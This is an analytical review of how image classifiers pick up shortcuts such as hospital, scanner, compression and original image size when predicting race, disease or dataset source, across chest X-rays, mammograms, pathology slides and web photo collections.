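It is weaker evidence about habits that hospitals share. If several hospitals X-ray more of their Black patients in bed with a mobile machine, a classifier that learns to recognise bedside X-rays will be better at predicting race at all of them. Restricting the data to one machine doesn't remove such habits, because staff can still use different positions and exposures. The word "presumably" also marks an assumption that the study didn't test.

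Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) tested how well a classifier could predict self-reported race without any image structure in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*. For each of 298,827 front-view X-rays, they calculated the percentage of pixels at each grey level from 1 to 255. Shuffling an X-ray's pixels would not change these percentages. Their best model, a set of decision trees, reached an AUC of 0.77 for distinguishing Black patients from all others.

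That figure is questionable because it comes from pooling MIMIC with X-rays from three other medical centres. The same kind of model scored 0.60 on MIMIC alone and 0.66 on the other centres together. By the study's counts, about 54% of the Black patients' pictures came from outside MIMIC, compared with 28% of other patients' pictures. Knowing only whether a picture came from MIMIC would therefore predict whether the patient was Black with an AUC of 0.63. Grey levels could well reveal the source, because the researchers converted the other centres' files themselves, while MIMIC's were already in the final format.

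The decision trees' AUC of 0.77 may also be an error. Their reported accuracy is 68.5%, although always answering "not Black" would be right about 75% of the time. A neural network given the same data had an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.68, so the two figures for the decision trees may have been swapped.

Burns and colleagues still found a signal, though a weaker one, in a better-controlled experiment on 5,718 X-rays of male inpatients aged 60 to 80, all taken with one model of machine at the same voltage and within a narrow range of exposures. A network that received only the percentage of pixels at each grey level reached an AUC of 0.67. Differences in build could account for some of this, since a larger body changes the balance of light and dark. With complete X-rays from the same machine model, AUC was 0.99 whether or not the researchers held voltage and exposure constant. Variation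 in those two settings is therefore not necessary for predicting race, though positioning and processing could still have varied.

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) examined such differences directly in two widely used datasets. The technical parameters used to take and process the X-rays influenced the predictions of models trained to recognise race. The results partly reflected biases in the original data, which undermines the assumption that imaging procedures were independent of race.

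One of these parameters is view position, the direction from which the machine takes the picture. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, with the X-ray source behind them, while staff X-ray many bedridden patients from the front. Side views look different from both. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness in CXR Diagnosis*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) cite Lotter's work as showing that view position and similar parameters contribute substantially to race prediction, so they left side views out of their experiments.

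*RadDiff* (2026), which compares sets of X-rays by describing their differences in words, goes further and attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. The evidence doesn't support a claim this strong. Acquisition and processing clearly contribute, but nobody has shown that they account for most of an AUC of 0.98, and Burns and colleagues got an AUC of 0.99 even with only front-view X-rays taken with one model of machine.

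### Predicting race and using it in a diagnosis

All the classifiers so far were trained to predict race. Hospitals are interested in classifiers that detect disease, and these might learn features that reveal race even without race labels. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by training a network to detect disease, freezing it, and training only a new last layer to predict race from its features. The new layer predicted race with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.86.

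Sutariya and Petersen ran a similar test on 224×224-pixel X-rays and tried to reduce the information about race. They either blacked out everything far from the lungs or cropped each X-ray to a box around them, then trained new networks to detect disease from the altered images. They trained only on MIMIC and used CheXpert as an external test set.

| Preparation | Race AUC, MIMIC | Race AUC, CheXpert | Disease AUC, MIMIC | Disease AUC, CheXpert |
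|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Masked | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Cropped | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Race was much harder to predict in Sutariya and Petersen's experiment than in Banerjee and colleagues', even without masking or cropping. Sutariya and Petersen used only front views, one image per patient and a test set balanced by race and disease, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these choices contributed to the gap.

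Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it lowered the race AUC on CheXpert with almost no loss in diagnostic performance, but it had no such effect on MIMIC. The cropped images may contain as much information about race as the originals, but in a form that transfers less well to another hospital. The effect on fairness was also mixed. Cropping reduced the average difference in disease AUC between racial groups from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but raised it slightly on MIMIC, from 0.033 to 0.035.

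The researchers also tried a method that evens out local contrast, which changes the grey levels throughout the image. The AUC for predicting race stayed the same on both datasets, so this network probably didn't depend much on the original grey-level percentages.

These numbers don't show that a network uses race to diagnose disease. Its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers can train a new last layer to predict race from certain features even if the original layer gives those features no weight when predicting pneumonia. Sutariya and Petersen cite a control by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much information about race in the features of a network trained on ImageNet photographs as in those of networks trained to detect a single disease. The ImageNet network had learned nothing about diagnosis, so a similar result for a disease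 network is weak evidence that it uses race as a shortcut.

Gichoya and colleagues nevertheless write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different racial groups. Their experiments didn't measure diagnostic errors, so they rely on earlier work, including Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues' *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (2021), which found that disease models more often wrongly classified Black patients as healthy. According to Sutariya and Petersen, such differences tend to disappear once researchers account for age, sex and the distribution of diseases.

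MIT News (2024) reports that the models best at predicting demographic characteristics also had the largest differences in diagnostic performance between groups. This correlation makes it more plausible that models use demographic shortcuts in diagnosis, but it could have another cause. For example, sensitivity to how a hospital took the X-ray could make a model both good at predicting race and more accurate at diagnosing some groups than others.

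An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose a disease model's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy patients and 2 for sick ones, and the model reports disease above a threshold of 1. It misses 16% of the sick patients. Suppose also that bedside X-rays lower every score by 0.5. Among bedside X-rays, the model still ranks sick patients above healthy ones just as well, so its AUC is unchanged, but it misses 31% of the sick patients. If Black patients have bedside X-rays more often, the model will miss their illnesses more often without using race. A 2026 study, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, likewise traces group differences to using one threshold for everyone.

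In the example, a separate threshold of 0.5 for bedside X-rays would bring the share of missed illnesses back to 16%. Lotter tried a similar correction, calibrating a disease model without demographic information, and it reduced the underdiagnosis bias that earlier researchers had found. At least part of that bias therefore came from differences that a developer can correct without knowing a patient's race.

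## Mammograms and tissue slides: diagnostic detail and scanner signatures

A classifier that diagnoses disease may need fine detail because the signs of disease can be small. On a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, an early sign of cancer can be a cluster of calcium specks, each well under a millimetre wide. But the fine detail in a medical image includes scanner noise and compression traces, which can reveal the hospital it came from. If one hospital sent most of the cancer cases, a classifier can score well by recognising that hospital. Shrinking or blurring the images may worsen a classifier's performance whether it relies on signs of disease or on traces of the hospital.

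### Small signs of disease

*Convolutional Networks and Transformers for Mammography Classification*, a 2023 study, compared two network designs on mammograms at sizes from 256×128 to 2048×1024 pixels. Performance improved with resolution up to about 1280×640, then levelled off. At the smallest size, the networks did much worse on images with calcium specks than on images with masses, which are larger lumps. The gap in Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect classification) was 0.305 at that size and only 0.012 at 1536×768.

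The sizes make this plausible. If a mammogram covers 24 centimetres from top to bottom, each pixel of the 256×128 version is 0.94 millimetres wide. A speck of 0.3 millimetres fills about a tenth of one pixel, so averaging cuts its contrast to about a tenth. At 1536×768 the same speck is about two pixels wide.

Carl Sabottke and Bradley Spieler (2020) found a similar difference on chest X-rays: higher resolution helped more with nodules, which are spots up to 3 centimetres wide, than with larger masses. They trained two networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, to detect eight conditions at resolutions from 32×32 to 600×600. According to Health Imaging's *Experts urge radiology to be more cognizant of image resolution’s impact*, most of the networks did best between 256 and 448 pixels per side.

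However, higher resolution also helped the networks detect an enlarged heart, which fills much of the picture. A gain from larger images therefore doesn't prove that the sign of disease is small, because a larger input may suit the network better, as it did in Richter and colleagues' experiments. More pixels don't always help. *Benefits of high-magnification and color information in computational pathology*, a 2026 review, describes one radiology study in which 64 pixels worked best out of a range from 32 to 1,024.

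Eye photographs are a clearer case. The first visible sign of diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a scattering of tiny red dots. In *Identifying the key components in ResNet-50 for diabetic retinopathy grading*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 at five image sizes to grade the disease from 0 (healthy) to 4. They measured its agreement with the correct grades using weighted kappa, which penalises each error by the square of the number of grades it is off. The score rose from 0.639 at 128×128 pixels to 0.803 at 512×512 and 0.816 at 1024×1024.

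Weighted kappa probably understates how much detecting the smallest lesions depends on resolution. An eye with only the tiny red dots is grade 1, and the penalty for calling it healthy is one sixteenth of the penalty for calling a grade 4 eye healthy.

### Compressing mammograms up to 11,000 times

*Impact of image compression on deep learning-based mammogram classification* (Jo, Choi and colleagues, 2021) tested how much compression a cancer classifier could tolerate, using 9,111 mammograms from one Korean hospital compressed with JPEG 2000. Strong JPEG 2000 compression mainly blurs a picture and leaves no block grid, because the format doesn't divide the picture into 8×8 blocks as ordinary JPEG does.

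The compression ratio is the original file size divided by the compressed file size. Radiological societies in Britain, Germany and Canada recommend ratios of 15, 20 and 25. Jo and colleagues tested ratios up to 11,000. At a ratio of 5,000, a 24-megabyte mammogram would shrink to 4.8 kilobytes, about the size of a page of plain text.

They trained a separate small network, with three convolutional layers, at each ratio to distinguish malignant cases from all others. They also tested each network on the other ratios, so retraining on degraded images can be compared with degrading only the test images. The table gives the AUCs.

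| Compression ratio of the test images | Network trained at the same ratio | Network trained on uncompressed images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uncompressed) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 11,000 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

At a compression ratio of 10,000, the network trained on uncompressed images lost 0.14. Retraining recovered 0.08, so more than half of the loss came from the network's unfamiliarity with compressed images or its reliance on detail it did not need. The remaining 0.06 may reflect information lost in compression.

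The network trained at 10,000 scored 0.82 on uncompressed mammograms, almost the same as on compressed ones, because it had never learned to use the fine detail that compression removes.

The steady scores up to 5,000 seem to conflict with the need for high resolution to detect calcium specks. Bright specks may survive because JPEG 2000, like ordinary JPEG, removes faint patterns first. Alternatively, the small network may never have used the specks, or the average may have hidden a drop in performance on the cases that had them. A larger network, ResNet-18, did worse on uncompressed mammograms, with an AUC of 0.80, so it doesn't show whether compression would harm a better classifier more. The result supports moderate compression for this type of classifier, but it doesn't show that mammograms lack useful fine detail.

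### Hospital signatures in tumour slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of tissue on glass slides. Laboratory staff preserve the tissue, cut it and stain it with two dyes, haematoxylin (blue-purple) and eosin (pink). A scanner then photographs the slide through a microscope. Laboratories do each of these steps differently. The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection that researchers have used to train many classifiers, contains more than 20,000 slide images from many hospitals.

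In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (2021), Howard, Dolezal and colleagues trained networks to recognise which hospital or other site had submitted a slide. Across six types of cancer, the average AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998. A network given only clinical facts about the patients and their tumours averaged 0.623, so differences between the patient groups explain little of the slide networks' accuracy.

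The usual remedy is colour normalisation, which adjusts the colours of each image to match a reference. Howard and colleagues tried several versions, including conversion to greyscale, and the AUC for recognising the site stayed above 0.85 with all of them. Normalisation also had little effect on texture statistics, which describe how often particular shades occur next to each other.

A further experiment used slides from a single hospital and changed the hue, saturation and brightness of some by up to 5%. A network identified the altered slides perfectly. Greyscale normalisation was the most effective method of hiding the changes, but the network's AUC was still 0.934, so removing colour evidently doesn't remove every trace of a change in staining.

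Howard and colleagues consider staining a main cause of the hospital signatures, but they did not test how much scanning and compression contribute. They cite earlier work in which JPEG quality strongly confounded the classification of TCGA slides. To limit the effect of resolution, they gave every image the same scale, about one micrometre per pixel. This makes cells the same size in pixels, but the resizing itself can leave different traces, because a slide scanned at 0.25 micrometres per pixel needs a fourfold reduction to reach that scale and one scanned at 0.5 needs only a twofold reduction.

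Networks can pick up hospital signatures without being trained to. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) trained a small classifier to predict the source of 8,579 TCGA slides. Its input was features from either DenseNet-121, which was trained only on ordinary photographs, or KimiaNet, a network of the same design trained to recognise cancer types from TCGA slides. Among the 24 institutions that had contributed the most slides, the classifier identified the correct one 70% of the time with DenseNet's features and 86% with KimiaNet's.

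Dehkharghanian and colleagues conclude that KimiaNet used hospital signatures to classify cancers. Its features were also better for recognising institutions within a single cancer type, by 14 percentage points on average. This weakens an objection they considered, that KimiaNet might recognise hospitals through the cancers they treat, since 57 of the 141 institutions had sent only one type.

This answers the objection but doesn't establish their conclusion. Training on slides may have made KimiaNet better at describing every property of a slide, including the stain. As with the X-ray networks whose features revealed a patient's race, the last layer may give that information no weight in the diagnosis.

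### Keeping hospitals apart in validation

Howard and colleagues compared two ways of validating a network to find out whether hospital signatures affect its predictions. Both divide the patients into three groups, train the network on two and test it on the third, and repeat until each group has been the test group. Standard validation spreads each hospital's patients across the groups, while preserved-site validation keeps them in one group, so the network is never tested on patients from a hospital it was trained on.

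Hospitals differ in size and in their patients, so assigning them to groups at random could leave one group with most of the cases of interest. Howard and colleagues chose the assignment that minimised

Σ (n_gf − N_f/3)²,

where n_gf is the number of patients in group g with outcome f, N_f is the total number with that outcome, and the sum runs over all groups and outcomes. In 55% of the comparisons, the groups were as well balanced as in standard validation.

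They tested 58 characteristics of patients and tumours. The AUC fell by 0.069 on average when no hospital's data appeared in both the training and test sets. Networks could predict 56 of the characteristics under standard validation, but 20 of those were no longer detectable with hospitals separated this way. The table gives some of the larger declines.

| Characteristic | Cancer | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals kept apart |
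|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| ALK fusion, a gene rearrangement | Lung (squamous) | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Three years without progression | Lung (squamous) | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucus-producing type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Predictions mostly worsened little or not at all for characteristics that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as the main types of breast cancer. Several common mutations also remained predictable. The networks had therefore learned real biology in some cases and mostly hospital signatures in others, even though all the slides came from the same collection.

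The results for ancestry in breast cancer are especially clear, because an AUC of 0.507 is close to chance. In contrast, the networks that predicted race from chest X-rays still worked at hospitals outside their training data. Howard and colleagues also checked the direction of the errors at the University of Chicago, the only site where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with standard validation more often wrongly predicted African ancestry there, as they would if they had learned to predict the most common ancestry at each hospital. But only three of the breast cancer patients there had European ancestry, so this evidence is weak.

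A decline under preserved-site validation can have other causes. Patients at the new hospital may differ, and a real biological link may exist at only one hospital. Some of the mutations were also rare, which makes their AUCs unstable.

Newer models have the same problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models trained on large collections of slides. Its robustness index compares how often images that a model represents as similar share a tissue or cancer type with how often they share a medical centre. A value above 1 means that tissue or cancer type has more influence than the centre. Only one model scored above 1, and only slightly. When classifiers built on these models got a cancer type wrong, the errors were traceable to images of other cancers from the same centre. Errors that follow the medical centre are stronger evidence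 of a shortcut than a general loss of accuracy is.

Later work extended the index into a benchmark called PathoROB. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the benchmark covers 28 biological classes from 34 centres.

### JPEG traces in a colorectal cancer dataset

NCT-CRC-HE-100K is a popular set of 100,000 images from colorectal cancer slides, each 224×224 pixels, sorted into nine classes such as fat, mucus, muscle and tumour. Another 7,180 images from 50 other patients serve as the test set. Ignatov and Malivenko (2024), in *NCT-CRC-HE*, found that the files, though saved as TIFFs, contained traces of earlier JPEG compression, and that its strength appeared to differ between classes. Many images of fat and empty background had obvious block patterns, which they attributed to a JPEG quality between 30 and 60. They estimated a quality above 70 for debris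 and normal tissue.

These estimates are based on the images' appearance, which may exaggerate the difference. Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset* that distortions are easier to notice in smooth areas and that complex texture can hide them. Fat and background are the smoothest classes. Measuring the gaps between the JPEG coefficients would be a better test, because the gaps depend on the encoder's rounding steps rather than on how visible the blocks are. Rodrigues and colleagues did confirm, with an automatic measure of image quality, that distortions affected one class disproportionately.

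Colour is even more informative about the classes. Ignatov and Malivenko trained a simple classifier on only three numbers per image, the average red, green and blue. It was right 53.8% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. With 48 numbers describing the distribution of colours, it reached 82.2%. Some of the colour differences are biological, since fat absorbs little stain and looks pale in any laboratory. But a classifier can evidently do well on this dataset without using cell shape.

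Ignatov and Malivenko re-saved the test images at lower JPEG qualities to check whether networks used the compression traces. They compared DeepCMorph, a large network designed to analyse cells, with the much smaller EfficientNet-B0.

| Test images | DeepCMorph | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0% | 97.7% |
| Re-saved at quality 80 | 96.8% | 97.2% |
| Re-saved at quality 60 | 96.2% | 96.9% |
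| Re-saved at quality 40 | 95.1% | 96.6% |
| Re-saved at quality 20 | 88.1% | 96.0% |

Ignatov and Malivenko conclude that large networks trained on this dataset tend to base decisions on low-level image quality, but the table gives only limited support for this. JPEG quality 40 is within the range they estimated for fat and background, so a network that relied heavily on compression strength should have mistaken many other tissues for those two classes. DeepCMorph lost only 1.9 points of accuracy at that setting. Its larger loss at quality 20 could be due to general fragility, and EfficientNet-B0 had an advantage because its training images included added blur and noise. The paper reports only overall accuracy for this test, so it isn't known whether the errors shifted towards the heavily compressed classes.

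The traces are a flaw in the dataset whether or not these networks used them. Testing on new patients doesn't remove the flaw, because the test images have similar artefacts.

### Separating disease from scanner

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) describes how a shortcut can arise when one institution contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones. As an invented example, suppose two hospitals each send 1,000 slides, of which 80% are malignant at the first and 20% at the second. A network that recognises only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.8 on the combined slides but 0.5 within either hospital.

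If that network and one that detects abnormal cell nuclei both rely on patterns about 4 pixels wide, a blur with σ = 2 leaves less than 1% of the contrast of either pattern. Both networks then fail, so the blur test doesn't distinguish between them.

Retraining on blurred slides doesn't solve the problem, because blurring leaves the hospital's colours in place. Downsampling can even remove signs of disease while leaving signs of which hospital the slide came from. Howard and colleagues found that their texture statistics still differed between hospitals on slides shrunk to 5 micrometres per pixel, where a typical nucleus is only one or two pixels wide.

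Other tests give different results for the two networks.

| Test | Network that detects disease | Network that recognises the scanner or hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring or shrinking the images | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Measuring AUC within one hospital | Stays high | Falls to about 0.5 |
| Training and testing on different hospitals | Stays fairly high | Falls |
| Scanning the same slide on two machines | Scores stay similar | Scores shift towards the label that was common with each machine |
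| Retraining with scanners balanced across labels | Stays fairly high | Falls |

Scanning the same slide on two scanners gives the most direct evidence of a scanner's effect, because the patient, tissue and stain are the same. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used a multi-scanner dataset and found that current models still had scanner bias. It added a training objective that reduced the scanner's influence. The models then predicted mutations in the cancer gene EGFR as well as before or better, so they didn't need the lost scanner information for that task.

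AUC alone can miss such a bias. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study of identical slides in which AUC stayed largely stable across scanners but calibration shifted. Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. As with the bedside X-rays, a scanner that lowers every score equally can cause more missed cancers without changing the AUC. Researchers should compare each slide's scores across scanners as well as the overall AUCs.

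Results are much harder to interpret when each machine photographs different patients. In *From Canon to Nikon*, Tang (2026) trained classifiers on Brazilian retinal photographs from one camera model and tested them on photographs from another. The AUC for detecting diabetic retinopathy hardly changed (0.940 on Canon photographs and 0.946 on Nikon), but for haemorrhages it fell from 0.804 to 0.569. Larger input images did not consistently reduce such losses. The Nikon photographs were more than twice as likely to be inadequate in quality, mostly because they showed the wrong part of the eye, so the camera itself may not have caused the losses.

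Tang's results for grading retinopathy severity show that the classifier matters too. At 392×392 pixels, the weighted kappa of one classifier fell from 0.692 on Canon photographs to 0.527 on Nikon ones. The kappa of another classifier, which used the same features from the same frozen network, rose from 0.635 to 0.705. The Nikon photographs contained enough information for grading, so poor image quality can't fully explain the first classifier's drop.

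Researchers can also remove the shortcut before training by matching resolution and compression across labels. One way is to convert every image to the coarsest resolution in the collection and save it with the same settings. This loses diagnostic detail, and traces of earlier processing can survive, as they do when a JPEG is saved twice. A better way is to select images so that each label has the same mix of hospitals, scanners and file settings, which keeps the detail. However, this requires cases of every label from every hospital, and many collections don't have them.

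If a collection does allow such matching, the blur test is more useful. A network trained on balanced data gains nothing from recognising the scanner, so if blur lowers its accuracy, the loss of the scanner signature is unlikely to be the cause. The network may still do worse because it is unfamiliar with blurred images, which researchers can check by retraining it on blurred images from the same balanced collection.

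## Naming the dataset a photograph came from

In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced "Name That Dataset", a game in which a classifier has to identify which research dataset a picture came from. Even the simple classifiers of the time did far better than chance. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with much larger and supposedly more varied collections of web photographs. Their networks still did well on blurred and shrunken pictures, so Liu and He concluded that the networks used more than processing traces. Two years later, other researchers disputed this, arguing that the networks could detect each photograph's original size.

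### The game and its controls

Liu and He's main experiment used three collections. YFCC contains photographs that people uploaded to Flickr, CC contains captioned pictures from across the web, and DataComp contains a filtered selection from a web archive. They trained a convolutional network about the size of ResNet-50 on a million pictures from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with 7,000 adjustable weights instead of 27 million still reached 72.4%.

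Twenty machine learning researchers found the game hard, averaging 45.4% accuracy on 100 pictures each, even with no time limit and as many labelled examples as they wanted. They associated YFCC with people and scenery, CC with cartoons, and DataComp with products on white backgrounds. Two also mentioned high resolution as a sign of YFCC.

Liu and He tested whether the networks relied on what they call low-level signatures, such as JPEG artefacts or the rounding of colours. They degraded the training and test pictures in the same way and trained a new network for each kind of degradation.

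| Pictures used for training and testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 84.7% |
| Gaussian blur, radius 3 | 80.9% |
| Gaussian blur, radius 5 | 78.1% |
| Reduced to 64×64 pixels | 78.4% |
| Reduced to 32×32 pixels | 68.4% |
| Strong random changes of colour | 80.2% |
| Strong random noise | 75.1% |

The degraded pictures evidently still contained plenty of information about their source. But because the networks were retrained on those pictures, the results don't show what the first network used to reach 84.7%.

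Liu and He also ruled out memorisation. They trained networks to tell apart three random samples from YFCC, and these networks never did better than chance on new pictures. The networks in the main experiment must therefore have learned differences that apply to whole collections. But those differences could be traces of image processing as well as differences in content, such as a larger share of landscapes.

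### How original size survives resizing

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, compared the pictures' original sizes, measured as the average of height and width. Most pictures around 100 pixels came from DataComp, while CC was the most common source of those around 640. YFCC's sizes were tightly clustered.

Liu and He noted that their network couldn't directly use differences in resolution, because it received every picture at 224×224 pixels. But resizing a picture leaves traces of its original size. To produce pictures 224 pixels wide, for example, the software has to enlarge a square picture that is 100 pixels wide and shrink one that is 640 pixels wide.

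The clearest trace of enlargement is missing detail. A picture 100 pixels wide can hold patterns of at most 50 cycles across, while one 224 pixels wide can hold up to 112. Enlarging the smaller picture to 224 pixels therefore leaves the range from 50 to 112 cycles nearly empty. A larger photograph shrunk to 224 pixels keeps most of its detail in that range.

Interpolation also leaves a regular rhythm. Along one row, linear interpolation computes a new pixel from its two nearest old neighbours, a and b, as (1 − t)a + tb, where t is how far the new pixel lies from a towards b. If the noise in each old pixel is independent and has variance v, the noise in the new pixel has variance

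((1 − t)² + t²) × v.

This equals v when the new pixel falls exactly on an old one and v/2 when it falls halfway between two. Each step along the enlarged row moves 100/224, or about 0.45, of an old pixel, so the strength of the noise rises and falls with a period of about 2.2 new pixels. For a picture originally 150 pixels wide, the period would be about 3.0 new pixels.

Specialists in detecting forged photographs have long used the periodic patterns that resizing leaves in an image. *Detection and Localization of Image Forgeries using Resampling Features and Deep Learning* (2017) describes a method that estimates how well each pixel's neighbours predict it, then looks for peaks in the Fourier transform of the result. *Boosting Image Forgery Detection using Resampling Features and Copy-move analysis* (2018) reports that enlargement is easier to detect than shrinking. One reason may be that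 careful shrinking averages many pixels at a time, which makes the pattern fainter.

The JPEG grid is another clue. Enlarging the thumbnail stretches its 8-pixel blocks to about 18 pixels, while shrinking the 640-pixel photograph reduces its blocks to about 3.

Liu and He's processing probably weakened some of these traces. Before training, they shrank any picture whose shorter side was over 500 pixels so that this side was 500 pixels, which made the largest pictures more alike. Neither this step nor the random cropping during training hides the difference between a thumbnail and a large photograph. A crop of average area is about 73 pixels wide in the thumbnail and 367 in a 500-pixel photograph, so the software enlarges the thumbnail's crop threefold and shrinks the photograph's.

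Such differences can remain measurable after resizing. *Label leakage through file headers* (Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi, 2026) examines a public mammogram dataset in which no suspicious image had the same dimensions as any normal one. Image dimensions alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.98. After the researchers resized every image to 224×224, four simple texture statistics, such as average edge strength, still gave an AUC of 0.85. Making the shorter sides equal before this resizing didn't lower the AUC. Real differences in tissue could account for some of this separation. But in part of another mammogram dataset, where all images had the same dimensions, similar statistics separated benign from malignant cases with an AUC of only 0.58.

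### Would blur and shrinking have removed the traces?

Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that Liu and He's degradations were largely ineffective against traces of the photographs' original size. Whether this is true of blur depends on when the blur was applied. If "radius" means σ, as in the PIL library, blurring a finished 224-pixel picture at radius 3 leaves about 0.01% of the contrast in patterns that repeat 50 times across the picture. Thumbnails and large photographs then both lack fine detail, so its absence no longer distinguishes them.

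Blurring images before resizing them, rather than after, would reveal their original size. Enlarging the thumbnail turns a 3-pixel blur into a 6.7-pixel blur, while shrinking the 640-pixel photograph reduces the same blur to about 1 pixel. Liu and He don't report which order they used.

The low-resolution results are harder to explain by missing detail. Accuracy was still 78.4% with 64×64 pictures, which hold at most 32 cycles across, and even a 100-pixel thumbnail has more than enough detail to fill a picture that small. Other traces could survive, including differences in noise and, if the software didn't smooth the pictures before shrinking them, aliasing. But no experiment has shown that these are strong enough to produce that accuracy.

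### Textures, two-step resizing and residuals

Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks of different designs on the same three collections. They used 10,000 pictures per collection, a hundredth as many as Liu and He, but started from networks already trained on ImageNet. The table gives the results of their main tests.

| | ConvNeXt V2 | EfficientViT | MViTv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 84.2% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
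| 100×100 textures assigned to DataComp | 80.8% | 83.1% | 74.6% |
| 640×640 textures assigned to DataComp | 22.6% | 23.3% | 26.0% |
| 640×640 textures assigned to CC | 51.0% | 57.1% | 49.3% |
| Accuracy after two-step resizing | 70.9% | 71.6% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy on residual images | 88.5% | 88.9% | 89.4% |

Saleknia and Sabokrou made 1,000 computer-generated textures at each size and gave them to the networks trained on ordinary pictures. All three networks assigned most of the small textures to DataComp, where small pictures are common, and about half of the large ones to CC. This is the most direct evidence that original size can change a trained network's answer, because their weights stayed the same and the textures showed no objects or scenes.

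It doesn't show how much size matters for real photographs. The networks had to choose one of three collections for patterns unlike anything in their training, and a weak cue may decide the answer when there are no others. Resizing also changes the scale of a pattern. If the generator draws blobs 10 pixels wide at both sizes, they end up 22 pixels wide in the enlarged textures and 3.5 in the shrunken ones. Large smooth blobs may resemble DataComp's logos and plain backgrounds whether or not the networks recognise enlargement.

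In the second test, the researchers shrank each picture to 112×112 pixels and enlarged it to 224×224, to weaken the traces of the usual resizing. Accuracy fell by 13 to 18 points. The smaller picture holds at most 56 cycles across, so a picture that began as a 100-pixel thumbnail no longer looks much less detailed than the others. But shrinking also removes all the real detail between 56 and 112 cycles, such as small print and the weave of clothes. Accuracy could therefore have fallen because the networks relied on the pictures' original size, on real fine detail, or on both.

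Liu and He's networks lost only 6.3 points at 64×64, which has a third as many pixels as 112×112. They trained on a hundred times as many pictures, so the drop in Saleknia and Sabokrou's test may be larger partly because those networks had too few pictures to learn the remaining cues well. Even after two-step resizing, all three networks were right more than twice as often as chance.

Saleknia and Sabokrou isolated what resizing removes by shrinking each picture to 224×224, enlarging it to its original size and taking the difference between this copy and the original. Networks trained only on these residual images did better than networks trained on the pictures themselves.

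The residuals contain much more than artefacts of resizing, which is how Saleknia and Sabokrou describe them. For a 640-pixel photograph, the residual consists mainly of patterns with more than 112 cycles across, including the sharp parts of real outlines and lettering. A 100-pixel thumbnail loses almost nothing when the software enlarges it to 224 pixels and shrinks it back, so its residual is nearly blank. A network can therefore estimate the original size well from the strength of the residual, which means the original files contain a strong cue to their source. But the residual consists largely of detail that an ordinary 224-pixel input lacks, so the 88.5% is weak evidence of what a network trained on ordinary inputs uses.

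Saleknia and Sabokrou also reinterpret Liu and He's finding that more training pictures improve accuracy, suggesting that a larger sample gives the network a better estimate of the picture sizes in each collection. But by their own measurements, 2,000 pictures are enough to reproduce CC's size distribution almost perfectly. In Liu and He's experiments, accuracy rose from 72.4% with 10,000 pictures per collection to 80.1% with 100,000 and 84.7% with a million. A better estimate of the size distribution can't explain those gains, although a network may need many pictures to learn to recognise faint traces of size.

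### Differences in what the pictures show

The collections also differ in their subjects. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, replaced the pictures from the same three collections with simpler versions and trained a new classifier on each kind. They trained for less time than Liu and He, so the baseline is 82.0%.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
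|---|---|
| Original picture | 82.0% |
| High-pass picture (over 40 cycles across) | 79.2% |
| Reconstruction from a compressed code | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Low-pass picture (up to 40 cycles across) | 70.4% |
| Map of object types | 69.8% |
| Paragraph describing the picture | 66.1% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |

The captions are the best evidence that subject matter differs between the collections. A vision-language model wrote them, and a text classifier named the collection from the words alone. The captions don't preserve interpolation patterns or JPEG blocks. An image's original size could still affect its caption if the model described blurry thumbnails more vaguely, but that seems unlikely to explain a score twice as high as chance.

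The outlines and object maps are less conclusive than they look, because Zeng and colleagues made them before cropping and resizing the pictures. An outline drawn from a thumbnail may therefore have been as coarse as the thumbnail. The reconstructions have a similar problem. Compressing a picture into a short code probably removes JPEG traces, but a blurry enlarged thumbnail is likely to stay blurry.

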